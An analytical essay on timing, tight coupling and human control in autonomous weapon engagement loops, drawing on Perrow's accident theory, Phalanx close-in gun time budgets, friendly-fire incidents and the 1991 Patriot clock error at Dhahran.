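# Timing, sequence and tight coupling in autonomous weapon engagements

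## What an engagement loop is and what makes it tightly coupled

An engagement loop is the repeated cycle in which a weapon system senses its surroundings, identifies what it has found, selects a target, fires and checks the result. Warships, ground-based missile batteries and armed drones all run such loops. People perform some steps and machines perform the rest, and the split varies between weapons and sometimes between settings on the same weapon. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that this definition is broad enough to include equipment that has existed for decades, such as missile interceptors, missiles that home on enemy radars and even landmines.

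Machines do many of these jobs because people may not have time to. A defender's time budget is the seconds between detecting a threat and the last moment when firing can still stop it. Against a fast missile, that can be less time than a person needs to make sense of the display. A loop under that kind of pressure is tightly coupled. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term for processes with little slack, meaning little spare time, few spare resources and few alternative paths by which people could notice and correct a fault. Perrow developed the idea after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, chiefly with nuclear and chemical plants in mind, but *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001), an encyclopedia article on the theory, also lists weapon systems among its examples.

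### One engagement, from the first alarm to the wreckage

*Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, part of a US Navy training manual, describes an imaginary engagement from start to finish. A guided-missile cruiser is about 300 nautical miles off a hostile country. The tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons when the captain is absent, is on watch at two in the morning.

An alarm sounds on a ship when a receiver that detects radar signals from other sources picks up one from the direction of the coast and compares it with a stored library. The receiver gives a direction but no distance. Moments later, the ship's long-range search radar gets a faint return at the edge of its range, and the two readings together give a position. The library match points to a type of attack aircraft that can carry anti-ship cruise missiles. Within minutes, the contact comes within range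 of a more precise radar, which adds altitude, and a series of plots gives its course and speed.

By now the ship holds a track, which is the system's running record of one detected object, with a number, position, speed and assigned identity. *The Fire Control Problem*, from the same manual, explains that the crew and their computers use the track both to judge how threatening the object is and to predict where a missile could meet it. The track needs constant updating because a bad one spoils both the judgement and the aim.

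A radar measures position and speed directly, but somebody has to infer identity. One common aid is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. An answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken and a neutral aircraft may lack the right equipment. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friend, foe or neutral; its platform type; and, where possible, its intent. The officer in the Navy's story never sends an IFF query. The type comes from the library match, and the intent comes from what happens next.

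As the aircraft nears the distance from which it could launch, its radar stops sweeping and locks on to a single target, a sign that it is about to fire a missile. The officer judges this to be hostile intent under the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a crew may use force. The officer selects a surface-to-air missile and informs the group's air defence commander. A computer predicts the intercept point, the system locks on, and the officer authorises the launch. The ship's sensors track both the aircraft and the missile, and the missile receives corrections in flight. Its warhead explodes near the target. The crew checks the result by following the aircraft down to the sea on radar and noting that the listening receiver has gone quiet. If the aircraft were still flying, the sequence would begin again, so "loop" describes it better than "chain".

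The aircraft's pilot was also going through an engagement loop, and was preparing to fire when a warning receiver showed the incoming missile with seconds left. If the officer had been somewhat slower, the ship might have been lost.

Real engagements are seldom as tidy as the one in the story, where there is only one contact and each piece of evidence arrives in order and agrees with the one before. *The Fire Control Problem* notes that a single target is rare. The U.S. Army's 2020 manual on air and missile defence, *FM 3-01*, describes the work as building a picture of the whole airspace, classifying and identifying all the tracks in it, assessing the threat each poses to defended places, and controlling the fire of subordinate units. The officer has to divide the available minutes among all of these tasks.

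### Boyd's four stages and the find-to-assess sequence

Military writers usually describe these steps with one of two models. The first is the OODA loop, in which John Boyd, a US Air Force officer and strategist, divided decision in conflict into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The second is the US military's "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess", which service members also call the kill chain. It grew out of a prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force chief of staff, who said in October 1996 that it would become possible early in the 21st century to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. The Air Force adopted the line as an unofficial slogan and later added "engage" and "assess", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

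Johnson, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, broke a naval engagement into 28 functions and assigned each one to both models. The cruiser's engagement fits their scheme like this:

| On the cruiser | Find-to-assess step and its purpose | Boyd's stage |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and faint radar return | Find: detect a possible target | Observe |
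| Position, and type of aircraft | Fix: identify it and locate it well enough to engage | Observe |
| Course and speed, updated continually | Track: keep continuous contact and refine the identity | Orient |
| Rules of engagement checked, missile chosen | Target: check restrictions, choose a weapon, get approval | Decide |
| Launch and guidance | Engage: confirm the target as hostile, order the attack | Act |
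| Radar follows the aircraft into the sea | Assess: compare the result with the aim | Act |

The fit with Boyd's diagram is imperfect at the point that matters most for mistaken shootings. Johnson and colleagues place "classify" and "identify" under observing. In Boyd's diagram, from *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, observation takes in outside information and unfolding circumstances, and orientation is where a person interprets them, drawing on previous experience, cultural traditions and analysis. Identifying an aircraft is surely part of orientation. If a crew treats an identity as something observed, it can carry a guess through the remaining steps as though it were a measurement.

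"Determine time available" is also oddly placed. It is number 18 of the 28 functions, so, read literally, the list has a crew work out how much time it has after using a good part of it. The Air Force makes an estimate earlier, in the fix step, when staff judge how long the target will remain open to attack. An attacker has until the target gets away, while the cruiser has until the missile arrives.

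### What tight coupling means, row by row

Perrow's table contrasts loose and tight coupling on six points.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delays | Possible | Not possible |
| Order of steps | Can change | Invariant |
| Methods | Alternatives available | Only one way to reach the goal |
| Slack in supplies, equipment, people | Possible | Little |
| Buffers and redundancies | Available by luck | Only those designed in |
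| Substitutions | Available by luck | Limited, and designed in |

Delay is the simplest row. The cruiser's crew cannot set the contact aside while they get a second opinion, because the aircraft keeps closing. A strike on a building allows more time. U.S. Air Force planners normally start detailed work on a day's scheduled attacks 72 hours ahead, while an attack on a target that turns up unexpectedly may have to be complete in minutes. According to Air Force doctrine, the steps in the two kinds of attack differ in timing but not in substance. The coupling therefore does not come from the steps themselves, which are loosely coupled against a bridge and tightly coupled against a missile.

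The order of the steps is less rigid than Perrow's "invariant" suggests. Air Force doctrine allows steps to overlap or run in parallel, and a crew that loses a track may have to fix the target again, or even find it again. But identification always has to come before launch, because a crew can revise an identification but usually cannot take back a missile. Running steps in parallel saves time, but it also removes pauses in which someone might have caught a mistake. The doctrine accepts that a compressed decision cycle brings more risk, since it leaves too little time for detailed coordination.

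The number of methods depends on what the defender owns and is willing to try. Johnson and colleagues count non-lethal measures against a threat as a "kill" too, so a ship that can jam or decoy a missile has more than one way to survive it. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a counter-drone handbook that treats shooting as the last and least preferred option. Its preferred options are making oneself an uninteresting target, undermining the drone operator's confidence and gaining time, none of which requires jammers or interceptors. Each such measure loosens the coupling a little if it works against the threat in question. Undermining an operator's confidence, for example, would not work against an anti-ship missile, which has no operator aboard.

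Slack in an engagement means missiles left in the launcher, radars free to take another look, and enough people on watch for one of them to doubt what the others believe. Buffers and substitutes are what remains when a part fails, and Perrow distinguishes those available by luck from those provided by design. In a university, another teacher can stand in for an absent one without anybody having planned it, but a ship whose radar fails can use a neighbour's track only if somebody installed the data link beforehand. Air Force planners keep aircraft on call and write procedures in advance for handing a target quickly to another part of the force, because nobody will improvise this within the time budget.

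### Interactive complexity is a separate property

Perrow distinguished coupling from interactive complexity, in which a system's parts can affect each other in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. Signs of complexity include interconnected subsystems, a shared component whose failure disables several functions at once, feedback loops, and operators who must rely on indirect information. Either property can occur without the other. In a dam, which is tightly coupled but simple, a failure spreads and nobody can stop it, but everyone understands what happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people there can usually reverse a bad decision.

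The operators at Three Mile Island could have handled any one of the four failures on its own, but the four coincided. According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016), the early failures and the automatic responses to them took 13 seconds, and the operators needed two hours and 20 minutes to discover that one valve had stuck open. Perrow called this a normal accident, one in which several failures interact unforeseeably in a complex, tightly coupled system, and held that such accidents are rare but inevitable in such systems. Perrow's chart of industries and institutions places military early warning in the same quadrant as nuclear plants.

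An engagement loop shows most of the signs. The cruiser's officer sees symbols on a screen, not the aircraft. The position comes from merging data from two sensors. If the radar return and the radar emission came from different aircraft, the system would give one aircraft the other's identity, and the threat assessment and choice of weapon would be based on that error even if both sensors were working perfectly.

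The two properties also call for opposite command structures. According to Perrow, tight coupling favours central control because the process is fast and only people at the top have the whole picture. But complexity favours control by people lower down, who are better placed to grasp an odd combination of small faults. Perrow saw no clear way to resolve this conflict short of redesign. The Air Force's answer is to give authority to fire to whichever command post has the best information, which is sensible if someone can identify that post in time.

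### In, on or out of the loop

Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, distinguishes three kinds of human control. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the machine carries on unless a person halts it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can supervise the machine and intervene in time. Many air-defence weapons have an automatic mode that nominally keeps a human on the loop, since the system fires on targets that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it.

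The three differ mainly in the time between a failure and its correction. Suppose a fault makes a weapon treat friendly aircraft as hostile. If it needs a person's approval for every shot, that person can refuse the next one. If it fires every three seconds and its supervisor takes 12 seconds to understand what is happening and stop it, it can fire about four shots first. With no supervisor, it keeps firing until it runs out of ammunition or targets. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it. This depends on the delay, the kind of warhead and target, the rate of fire, the ammunition aboard and the area within reach.

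Scharre compares radar-hunting weapons that have the same faulty seeker. A HARM, a missile that a pilot launches at a particular radar, flies for about four and a half minutes and has little chance to find a wrong target. A Harpy, a drone that circles over a wide area and dives into a radar, can search for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to recall it. Each can hit only one wrong target. A hypothetical reusable drone that carried several missiles and fired them without human approval could hit a wrong target with each one.

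A person in the loop may not prevent the first error. The operator may not learn of the fault until after a bad shot, and Scharre's scheme assumes that the operator has enough information to make a real decision and is not approving by rote. But the operator can stop a single unintended engagement, meaning force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to target, from becoming a series.

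The boundary between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is blurred. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, calls it a difference of degree and gives the example of a sentry gun that selects and engages its own targets but that a commander can switch off. The entry calls on-the-loop weapons semi-autonomous, but Scharre keeps that word for weapons that wait for approval, and the Pentagon's definition counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous. The time left to intervene is a better guide than the label, since an operator with a stop button is on the loop when a slow aircraft is minutes away but out of it when a missile is three seconds away.

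### Unattended, late or out of order

One can find the coupling in any engagement loop by asking what happens if the loop is left unattended, if a step is late, or if the steps occur in the wrong order. A small invented case shows how much the answers can differ.

A ship's radar detects an object 24 kilometres away, flying straight at the ship at 300 metres a second. The ship's interceptor flies at 600 metres a second and must meet the object at least three kilometres out. The object needs 70 seconds to reach that point and the interceptor needs five, so the crew has a time budget of 65 seconds before it must launch. The crew takes 15 seconds to establish a track, 10 to send an IFF query and wait for the reply, 20 to decide, and 10 to launch. The interceptor leaves after 55 seconds, with 10 to spare. If the object is a missile, the ship survives. If it is a friendly aircraft, the crew receives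 its reply at 25 seconds and does not fire.

If the IFF query takes 25 seconds instead of 10, perhaps because the operator repeats it to be sure, the launch against a missile comes at 70 seconds, which is five seconds too late. The same delay would be harmless against a slower object.

The query could instead move to the end, after the launch, with every duration unchanged. The interceptor then leaves at 45 seconds, which gives better protection against a missile. But if the object is a friendly aircraft, its reply arrives at 55 seconds, and the interceptor reaches it less than two seconds later.

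Finally, the system can run in automatic mode with no operator present. Without the 20 seconds of human decision, the interceptor launches at 35 seconds, and a friendly aircraft is safe only if its transponder works. An officer might have used those 20 seconds to recognise a damaged aircraft returning home. With nobody at the console, the system will also fire on the next aircraft that doesn't return a transponder signal.

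## Close-in guns that fire on their own and the seconds a human has

Most large warships carry a weapon that can carry out an entire engagement without a human operator. The most common is Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun with six rotating barrels, which the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980. It is the last defence against missiles that get past a ship's longer-range interceptors and decoys. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article from a US Navy weapons laboratory, says such guns are meant to provide "automated responses that exceed human reaction times".

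### From search to kill assessment

The US Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) lists the functions the Phalanx gun performs by itself: search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. On the cruiser in the training manual, those jobs took several sensors, a computer and an officer. Phalanx does them all from one mount, which needs little from the ship beyond electricity and cooling water, so it can keep working after damage elsewhere on board.

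A search antenna measures the direction, distance, height, speed and heading of objects around the ship. The computer discards any object that is moving away. It checks whether each remaining object is on course to hit the ship or could still turn and do so, and whether its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust within limits. An object that passes both checks becomes a target.

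None of these tests checks who owns the object, and Phalanx does not send an IFF query. It identifies a target by how it moves, so a friendly aircraft that flies towards the ship at the right speed can pass these tests.

The mount swings towards the target, and a second antenna with a much narrower view takes over at about 4.5 nautical miles (8.3 kilometres). The computer waits until the chance of a hit is highest, and the gun opens fire at around one nautical mile. During the burst, the radar follows both the target and the outgoing bullets, and the computer uses the gap between them to correct the aim. If the radar then finds that the target is still coming, the gun fires again.

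*Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a naval training text, describes two main modes, set on a control panel. In automatic mode, the computer program runs the whole engagement unless the operator overrides it manually, so the human is on the loop. In manual mode, the program does the same work up to the shot, then displays "recommend fire" and waits for the operator to fire the gun, which puts the human in the loop.

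The current version also has control stations where operators can see and identify a target before engaging it, according to *Last line of defense*, a web page by the gun's manufacturer, RTX. This helps against a helicopter or a speedboat, but whether it helps against a missile depends on how many seconds the operator has.

### The time budget against a sea-skimming missile

A ship's radar cannot detect a missile that is still below the horizon. For an antenna at height *h* above the sea, Pythagoras' theorem puts the horizon at a distance of about √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere usually bends radar waves slightly downwards, so they reach a little further, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, the formula becomes 4.12√*h*. The missile is above the surface too, so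 its own horizon distance has to be added:

*d* ≈ 4.12 × (√*h* of antenna + √*h* of missile)

Suppose the antenna is 15 metres up and the missile flies five metres above the waves. Then *d* is 4.12 × (3.87 + 2.24), or about 25.2 kilometres. The training text gives speeds of Mach 0.9 for subsonic anti-ship missiles and Mach 2 or more for supersonic ones. Near sea level, Mach 0.9 is about 306 metres a second and Mach 2 about 680. A missile that comes over the horizon hits the ship 82 seconds later at Mach 0.9, or 37 seconds later at Mach 2.

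A person cannot use all the time before impact to decide whether to fire. Phalanx has an effective range of about 1.5 kilometres, and its bullets take about 1.5 seconds to travel that far. The gun should start firing about 1.5 seconds before the missile reaches that range, because from there the missile needs only 4.9 seconds to hit the ship at Mach 0.9, or 2.2 seconds at Mach 2. Even if the bullets hit the missile, a very late hit may not save the ship. In a 1983 exercise, the Phalanx on the US frigate Antrim hit a target drone at close range, and the wreckage bounced off the sea into the ship, where it started a fire and killed a civilian instructor.

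If the machine needs another five seconds to settle its track and aim (an assumed figure), the time left for a person is:

*t* = (*d* − 1.5 km) ÷ speed − 1.5 s − 5 s

That gives 71 seconds against the subsonic missile and 28 against the supersonic one. An officer who takes 20 seconds to decide, as in the invented case above, would be in time against both.

But this assumes that the radar detects the missile as soon as it crosses the horizon and that the crew respond at once. Missiles are small, waves clutter the radar picture, and the crew may first try to stop the missile by other means. The table therefore repeats the calculation for a crew that first considers the gun when the missile is 8.3 kilometres away, where the tracking antenna takes over.

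| Missile speed | Distance at the start | Time to impact | Left for a person | After a 20-second decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.9 | 25.2 km | 82 s | 71 s | 51 s to spare |
| Mach 2 | 25.2 km | 37 s | 28 s | 8 s to spare |
| Mach 0.9 | 8.3 km | 27 s | 16 s | 4 s too late |
| Mach 2 | 8.3 km | 12 s | 3.5 s | 16.5 s too late |

A 20-second approval is fast enough only if the crew starts deciding while a missile flying at Mach 0.9 is at least 9.6 kilometres away, or one flying at Mach 2 is at least 19.5 kilometres away. If they start later, approval comes too late to stop the missile from hitting.

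Better detection can add as much time as a quicker operator. Raising the antenna from 15 metres to 30 would extend the horizon by 6.6 kilometres and add nearly 10 seconds against the Mach 2 missile, about the same as halving the officer's decision time. A missile that flies lower offsets some of this gain.

Approving each shot is harder when several missiles arrive close together. If two arrive three seconds apart, the second request for approval comes while the officer is still working on the first. The crew could approve a whole group of targets in advance, but that is almost the same as switching on automatic mode.

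### How much damage a fault can do in two seconds

The speed that makes a close-in gun useful against a missile is harmful when the gun has the wrong target. Phalanx's scores vary widely across the five components of Scharre's damage potential.

| Part of damage potential | Phalanx |
|---|---|
| Hazard of the weapon and its targets | 20-millimetre metal penetrators, built to break up a missile but able to pierce an aircraft or a ship's bridge |
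| Delay before a person corrects the fault | Two seconds for a bare reaction, longer if the operator must first work out what is wrong |
| Speed of engagement | 75 rounds a second against missiles and aircraft, 50 against threats such as small boats |
| Magazine depth | 1,550 rounds |
| Reach | About 1.5 km effective, 5.5 km at most |

The fact sheet gives the higher rate of fire as 4,500 rounds a minute. If a human takes two seconds to react, the gun fires 150 rounds at that rate, nearly a tenth of its magazine, or 100 at the lower rate. At the higher rate, a supervisor who takes 12 seconds stops the gun after 900 rounds, and one who takes 21 seconds acts after the magazine is empty. The override also cannot stop rounds already in the air.

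Two seconds is a generous assumption because it describes an operator who is watching the right display with a hand near the switch and already knows that the target is wrong. Staying vigilant is a separate problem, which the Patriot missile cases show more clearly.

Scharre compares the human override on an autonomous weapon to the controls in a self-driving car. A steering wheel and brake add real protection when the car is moving slowly and the driver is attentive, but offering the wheel to an inattentive person at motorway speed in dense traffic provides only "the illusion of control". Phalanx in automatic mode can be like either case. The override is nearly useless during a burst, but the operator has plenty of time to switch the gun off if it has been pointing at friendly helicopters all afternoon without firing.

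*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), similarly argues that operators of tightly coupled systems in general may miss what matters because it is physically out of sight or happens too fast for them to respond. The paper concludes that pairing people with machines will not, on its own, prevent accidents with autonomous weapons.

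Scharre also recommends that militaries add up the potential damage from all weapons of one type, because a software flaw in one is probably present in the rest. Identical guns will make the same mistake in the same situation, while people tend to make different ones. Phalanx's short range limits this danger, because a flaw shared by a hundred guns on scattered ships can harm only what comes within a few kilometres of each. The same flaw in a hundred long-range drones could do harm across a whole region.

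### Four times the wrong people were hit

On 13 October 1989, the US Navy's El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone during an exercise off the American East Coast. The gun hit the drone, but as the wreckage fell towards the sea, the system treated it as a continuing threat and fired again. Some of the bullets struck the bridge of another American ship, Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer. Search, tracking and the first burst had all worked, but the kill assessment failed, so the system repeated its engagement loop when it should have stopped.

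In the best-known case, on 25 February 1991 during the Gulf War, an Iraqi battery fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles towards a group of allied ships. The battleship Missouri launched chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material that distract incoming missiles. A few kilometres away, the Phalanx on the frigate Jarrett was in automatic target-acquisition mode. It locked on to the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit Missouri, but nobody was hurt. The British destroyer Gloucester defeated the Iraqi attack with its Sea Dart missiles.

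Missouri was two to three nautical miles from Jarrett, well beyond the distance at which Phalanx can reliably hit a missile but still roughly within range of its bullets. Missouri's crew fired chaff to fool the radars in the Iraqi missiles, but it also fooled the radar on Jarrett. Firing chaff and having the gun ready were each sensible responses to the attack. The trouble came from their combination, which makes this an example of what Perrow calls interactive complexity.

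Even a quick operator could have done little, because a Phalanx fires four rounds in less than a tenth of a second. Preventing the hits would have required acting earlier, for example by keeping the gun in manual mode or warning Jarrett about the chaff. The Ship Self-Defense System, which the naval training text also describes, coordinates guns, missiles and decoys, and merges radar tracks with IFF replies. But it does this aboard a single ship, and the chaff came from a different one.

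On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 Intruder with its Phalanx gun during an exercise about 2,400 kilometres west of Oahu, Hawaii. The A-6, from the aircraft carrier Independence, was towing a radar target for the gun to shoot at. The gun either locked on to the aircraft from the start or acquired the target and then tracked up the cable to the aircraft. Both crew members ejected safely. An investigation found that Yugiri's gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the A-6 had left the area in which the gun could engage it.

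The aircraft was supposed to get clear before the gun fired, but the officer gave the order to fire first. The gun could not make up for this mistake, because an aircraft within its engagement area can meet the tests for a target just as a missile can. No missile was coming, so the crew had time to wait another minute or send the aircraft round again. The steps were loosely coupled until the officer gave the order, after which the crew had perhaps a second or two to save the aircraft.

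The deadliest of the four incidents happened on land, with a different gun. On 12 October 2007, a computer-controlled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun with two 35-millimetre barrels opened fire on South African soldiers during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape, killing nine and injuring 14. The cause is disputed. A defence force spokesman initially assumed a mechanical problem and said the gun seemed to have jammed before firing uncontrollably. Press reports raised the possibility of a computer error. A military inquiry later pointed to a mechanical failure.

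If the mechanical explanation is right, Lohatla is poor evidence about machines that choose their own targets, because the gun may not have chosen anything. It would still be evidence about the effect of human reaction time. The two barrels together fire about 18 rounds a second, so if a person takes two seconds to react, the gun fires around 37 rounds in that time, each much heavier than a Phalanx bullet. No one can stop a gun like this in time once it points at the soldiers beside it, so they need it to be incapable of pointing at them.

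### What an inactive gun can cost

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the US frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. The United States was not a party to the Iran-Iraq War, and Stark's crew did not expect an attack. The ship's Phalanx was in standby mode and its decoy launchers were not armed. Both missiles hit, killing 37 sailors and wounding 21. According to Saddam Hussein, the pilot had mistaken the frigate for an Iranian tanker. Phalanx could not stop either missile while in standby, and it is unknown whether it would have stopped both if it had been active.

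At about 11:30 p.m. Yemeni time on 30 January 2024, Houthi forces fired one anti-ship cruise missile and the US destroyer Gravely shot it down in the Red Sea, without injuries or damage, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East. The missile had come within a nautical mile of the ship, and Military Times (2024) reported that a senior defence official had confirmed that Gravely used its Phalanx close-in gun. The official would not explain why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile first. Earlier intercepts in the campaign had taken place eight miles or more from the ships, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, and no American ship had needed its close-in gun before.

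Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, gives a speed of around 1,100 kilometres an hour for Houthi cruise missiles such as the Al Mandeb 2, or about the 306 metres a second used in the table above. At that speed, a missile takes 42 seconds to arrive from eight miles away and six seconds from one nautical mile. The outer defences normally gave a crew about half a minute to try something else after a miss. By the time of Gravely's intercept, that time had run out, and an officer who began a 20-second decision then would not have finished it before the missile hit.

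CENTCOM did not mention the gun or its mode in its release, so the incident does not prove that the gun fired without human approval. A crew with an earlier warning might have left Phalanx in manual mode and immediately approved its recommendation to fire. But to approve it in time, the officer would have needed to decide beforehand that anything on that bearing was hostile, so the final approval would have added very little to that decision.

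American ships came under much heavier attack in 2026, but it is hard to tell how much their guns contributed to the defence. CENTCOM (2026) reported that Iranian forces launched missiles, drones and small boats as three destroyers passed through the Strait of Hormuz on 7 May. *US Navy destroys Iranian missile facilities following attack on ships*, an article on the Nigerian news site Pulse, lists Phalanx among the weapons that stopped the attack, but this is weak evidence by itself. Bahtic (2026) credits the destroyer Spruance with downing 12 drones and four missiles during a deployment that year, but a destroyer has longer-range weapons for such targets and may never have needed its gun.

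The evidence from land is better. The US Army mounts Phalanx on trailers to protect bases and embassies, as part of a system called C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar). During an attack on the US embassy in Baghdad in March 2026, a witness saw at least three drones approaching. C-RAM shot down two and the third hit the compound, according to The Media Line's *Drones, Rockets Strike US Embassy in Baghdad as Regional Attacks Spread*. The guns can also be targets themselves. Footage examined by the fact-checking site Misbar (2026) shows a damaged C-RAM system with its radar dome destroyed.

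A drone is also much slower than a missile. At 50 metres a second, it takes 30 seconds to cross the last 1.5 kilometres, long enough for a person to look at a camera image and decide whether to fire. If three drones arrive together from different directions, that might not be enough time. How far the bullets travel matters more over a city than at sea, because those that miss can fall on people and buildings. Army Recognition, a trade publication, reports that C-RAM fires high-explosive tracer rounds. These rounds destroy themselves in flight if they hit nothing, which reduces the damage they can do on the ground without slowing the gun down.

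### Choosing the mode before the attack

Comparing the 37 deaths on Stark with the one on Iwo Jima is too crude to show that automatic mode is safer. The comparison leaves out how many hours the guns spend in each mode and how many friendly aircraft pass within range, and near misses may never become public. It also compares an attack with an exercise, where there is no real missile to stop, so automatic fire carries a risk but offers no protection.

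The United States has used defensive systems that apply lethal force autonomously, such as Phalanx and C-RAM, for decades. Hall (2017), writing as an analyst for the US Joint Staff in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, thinks their record shows a need for safeguards against civilian casualties, premature fire, fratricide and unintended escalation. That seems right, and the short time available suggests putting safeguards in place before an engagement. A person usually cannot make a useful decision in the last six seconds, but can decide an hour earlier whether the gun should be in automatic mode at all. Rules can also limit how long and over what area the gun may operate in that mode.

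The earlier the captain makes the decision, the less the captain knows. A captain who switches the gun to automatic at noon does not know what will be flying towards the ship at ten past. That matters little if the ship is alone and expects an attack, but it is a reason to keep the gun in manual mode in busy airspace when no attack is likely. Jarrett's situation was a difficult one between these two, with real missiles on the way and a friendly battleship within range of its gun.

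## The Patriot missile system in 1991 and 2003

A Patriot crew has to make the same choice of mode as a ship's captain, usually under much busier skies. The US Army fielded Patriot in 1984 to shoot down aircraft from the ground, and later adapted it to stop ballistic missiles. Its interceptors fly much further than Phalanx bullets, so the system can do more damage and has more friendly aircraft within range. In February 1991, a battery failed to fire at an incoming missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In March and April 2003, batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard.

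### How a battery works

A Patriot battery has one radar, a control station, eight launchers and a communications relay, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. About six batteries form a battalion. The battalion's command post, called the Information and Coordination Central, coordinates the batteries and connects them to higher headquarters.

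The Patriot's radar scans the sky with pulses, and a computer builds the echoes into tracks. The computer classifies each track by its flight profile and by whether it answers an IFF query, then displays a matching symbol. Two soldiers sit side by side at screens in the control station. Riggs (2004), a television reporter who spent part of the Iraq war with a Patriot battalion, describes their jobs in *Blue On Blue*. An assistant uses a joystick to select a track and start identifying it, and a tactical control officer makes the decisions.

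Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that how much the officer has to decide depends on the mode. In semi-automatic mode, the computer helps with the engagement, but an operator has to authorise the launch. In automatic mode, as on Phalanx, the operator can only step in to stop the engagement. The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode. Each launcher also has its own setting, and a launcher on standby will not fire until someone returns it to ready.

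Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American missile defence system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was designed to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded air, where a computer is more likely to misidentify something. Once an engagement begins in automatic mode, operators also have few points at which they can influence it. Early studies advised against using the mode for aircraft, and the Army at first told units not to use it at all. The Army began using it in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles and the engagements were too fast and complicated for people to run step by step.

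### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, a Scud hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 American soldiers and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. Alpha Battery, which was guarding the nearby air base, did not fire.

Patriot's designers had planned for Soviet aircraft flying at up to Mach 2, and for batteries that moved every few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia the system stayed in one place and faced missiles flying at about Mach 5. When the radar first detected an object that resembled a Scud, the computer calculated where it should appear next and ignored everything outside that area, called the range gate. The computer confirmed the object as a Scud and kept tracking it only if it appeared inside the gate. Otherwise, the crew had no engagement to approve or stop.

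The prediction depended on the object's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so after an hour it stood at 36,000. The computer converted this count to seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. In binary, one tenth is an endless fraction, 0.000110011001100…, just as one third is endless in decimal, but the computer's registers held only 24 bits. GAO does not print the stored value, but cutting the fraction off after 23 binary places reproduces all the errors in its table. The computer would then have used about 0.0999999046 instead of 0.1, which is too small by 0.0000000954.

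Each tick of the clock therefore lost about a ten-millionth of a second:

clock error ≈ hours running × 36,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds

shift of the range gate ≈ clock error × speed of the missile

| Hours running | Ticks | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

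The distances are GAO's and correspond to a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres a second. GAO's text gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 metres a second, which would make the shift at 100 hours about 575 metres. Either shift is far too large for the system to track a Scud. Patriot officials told GAO that the system would lose a Scud if the gate shifted by 50 percent, and Israeli data showed a 20 percent shift after eight hours. Since the error grows in proportion to time, the shift would reach 50 percent after about 20 hours. If the 55-metre shift at eight hours was 20 percent of the gate's width, the gate was roughly 275 metres across, and after 100 hours it had shifted by two and a half times its width.

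Rebooting the system would have cleared the accumulated error, because the clock restarted at zero. A reboot took 60 to 90 seconds. Rebooting every eight hours would have kept the shift to 55 metres or less and taken up about 0.3 percent of the battery's operating time.

The Army's Patriot project office received the Israeli data on 11 February. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders to their own batteries because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February, it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate and told them new software was coming. It did not specify how long was too long, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. They had not used the Israeli data to calculate the limit either, though this takes only one line of arithmetic.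 Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud came, so its crew had last restarted it on or before 21 February. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

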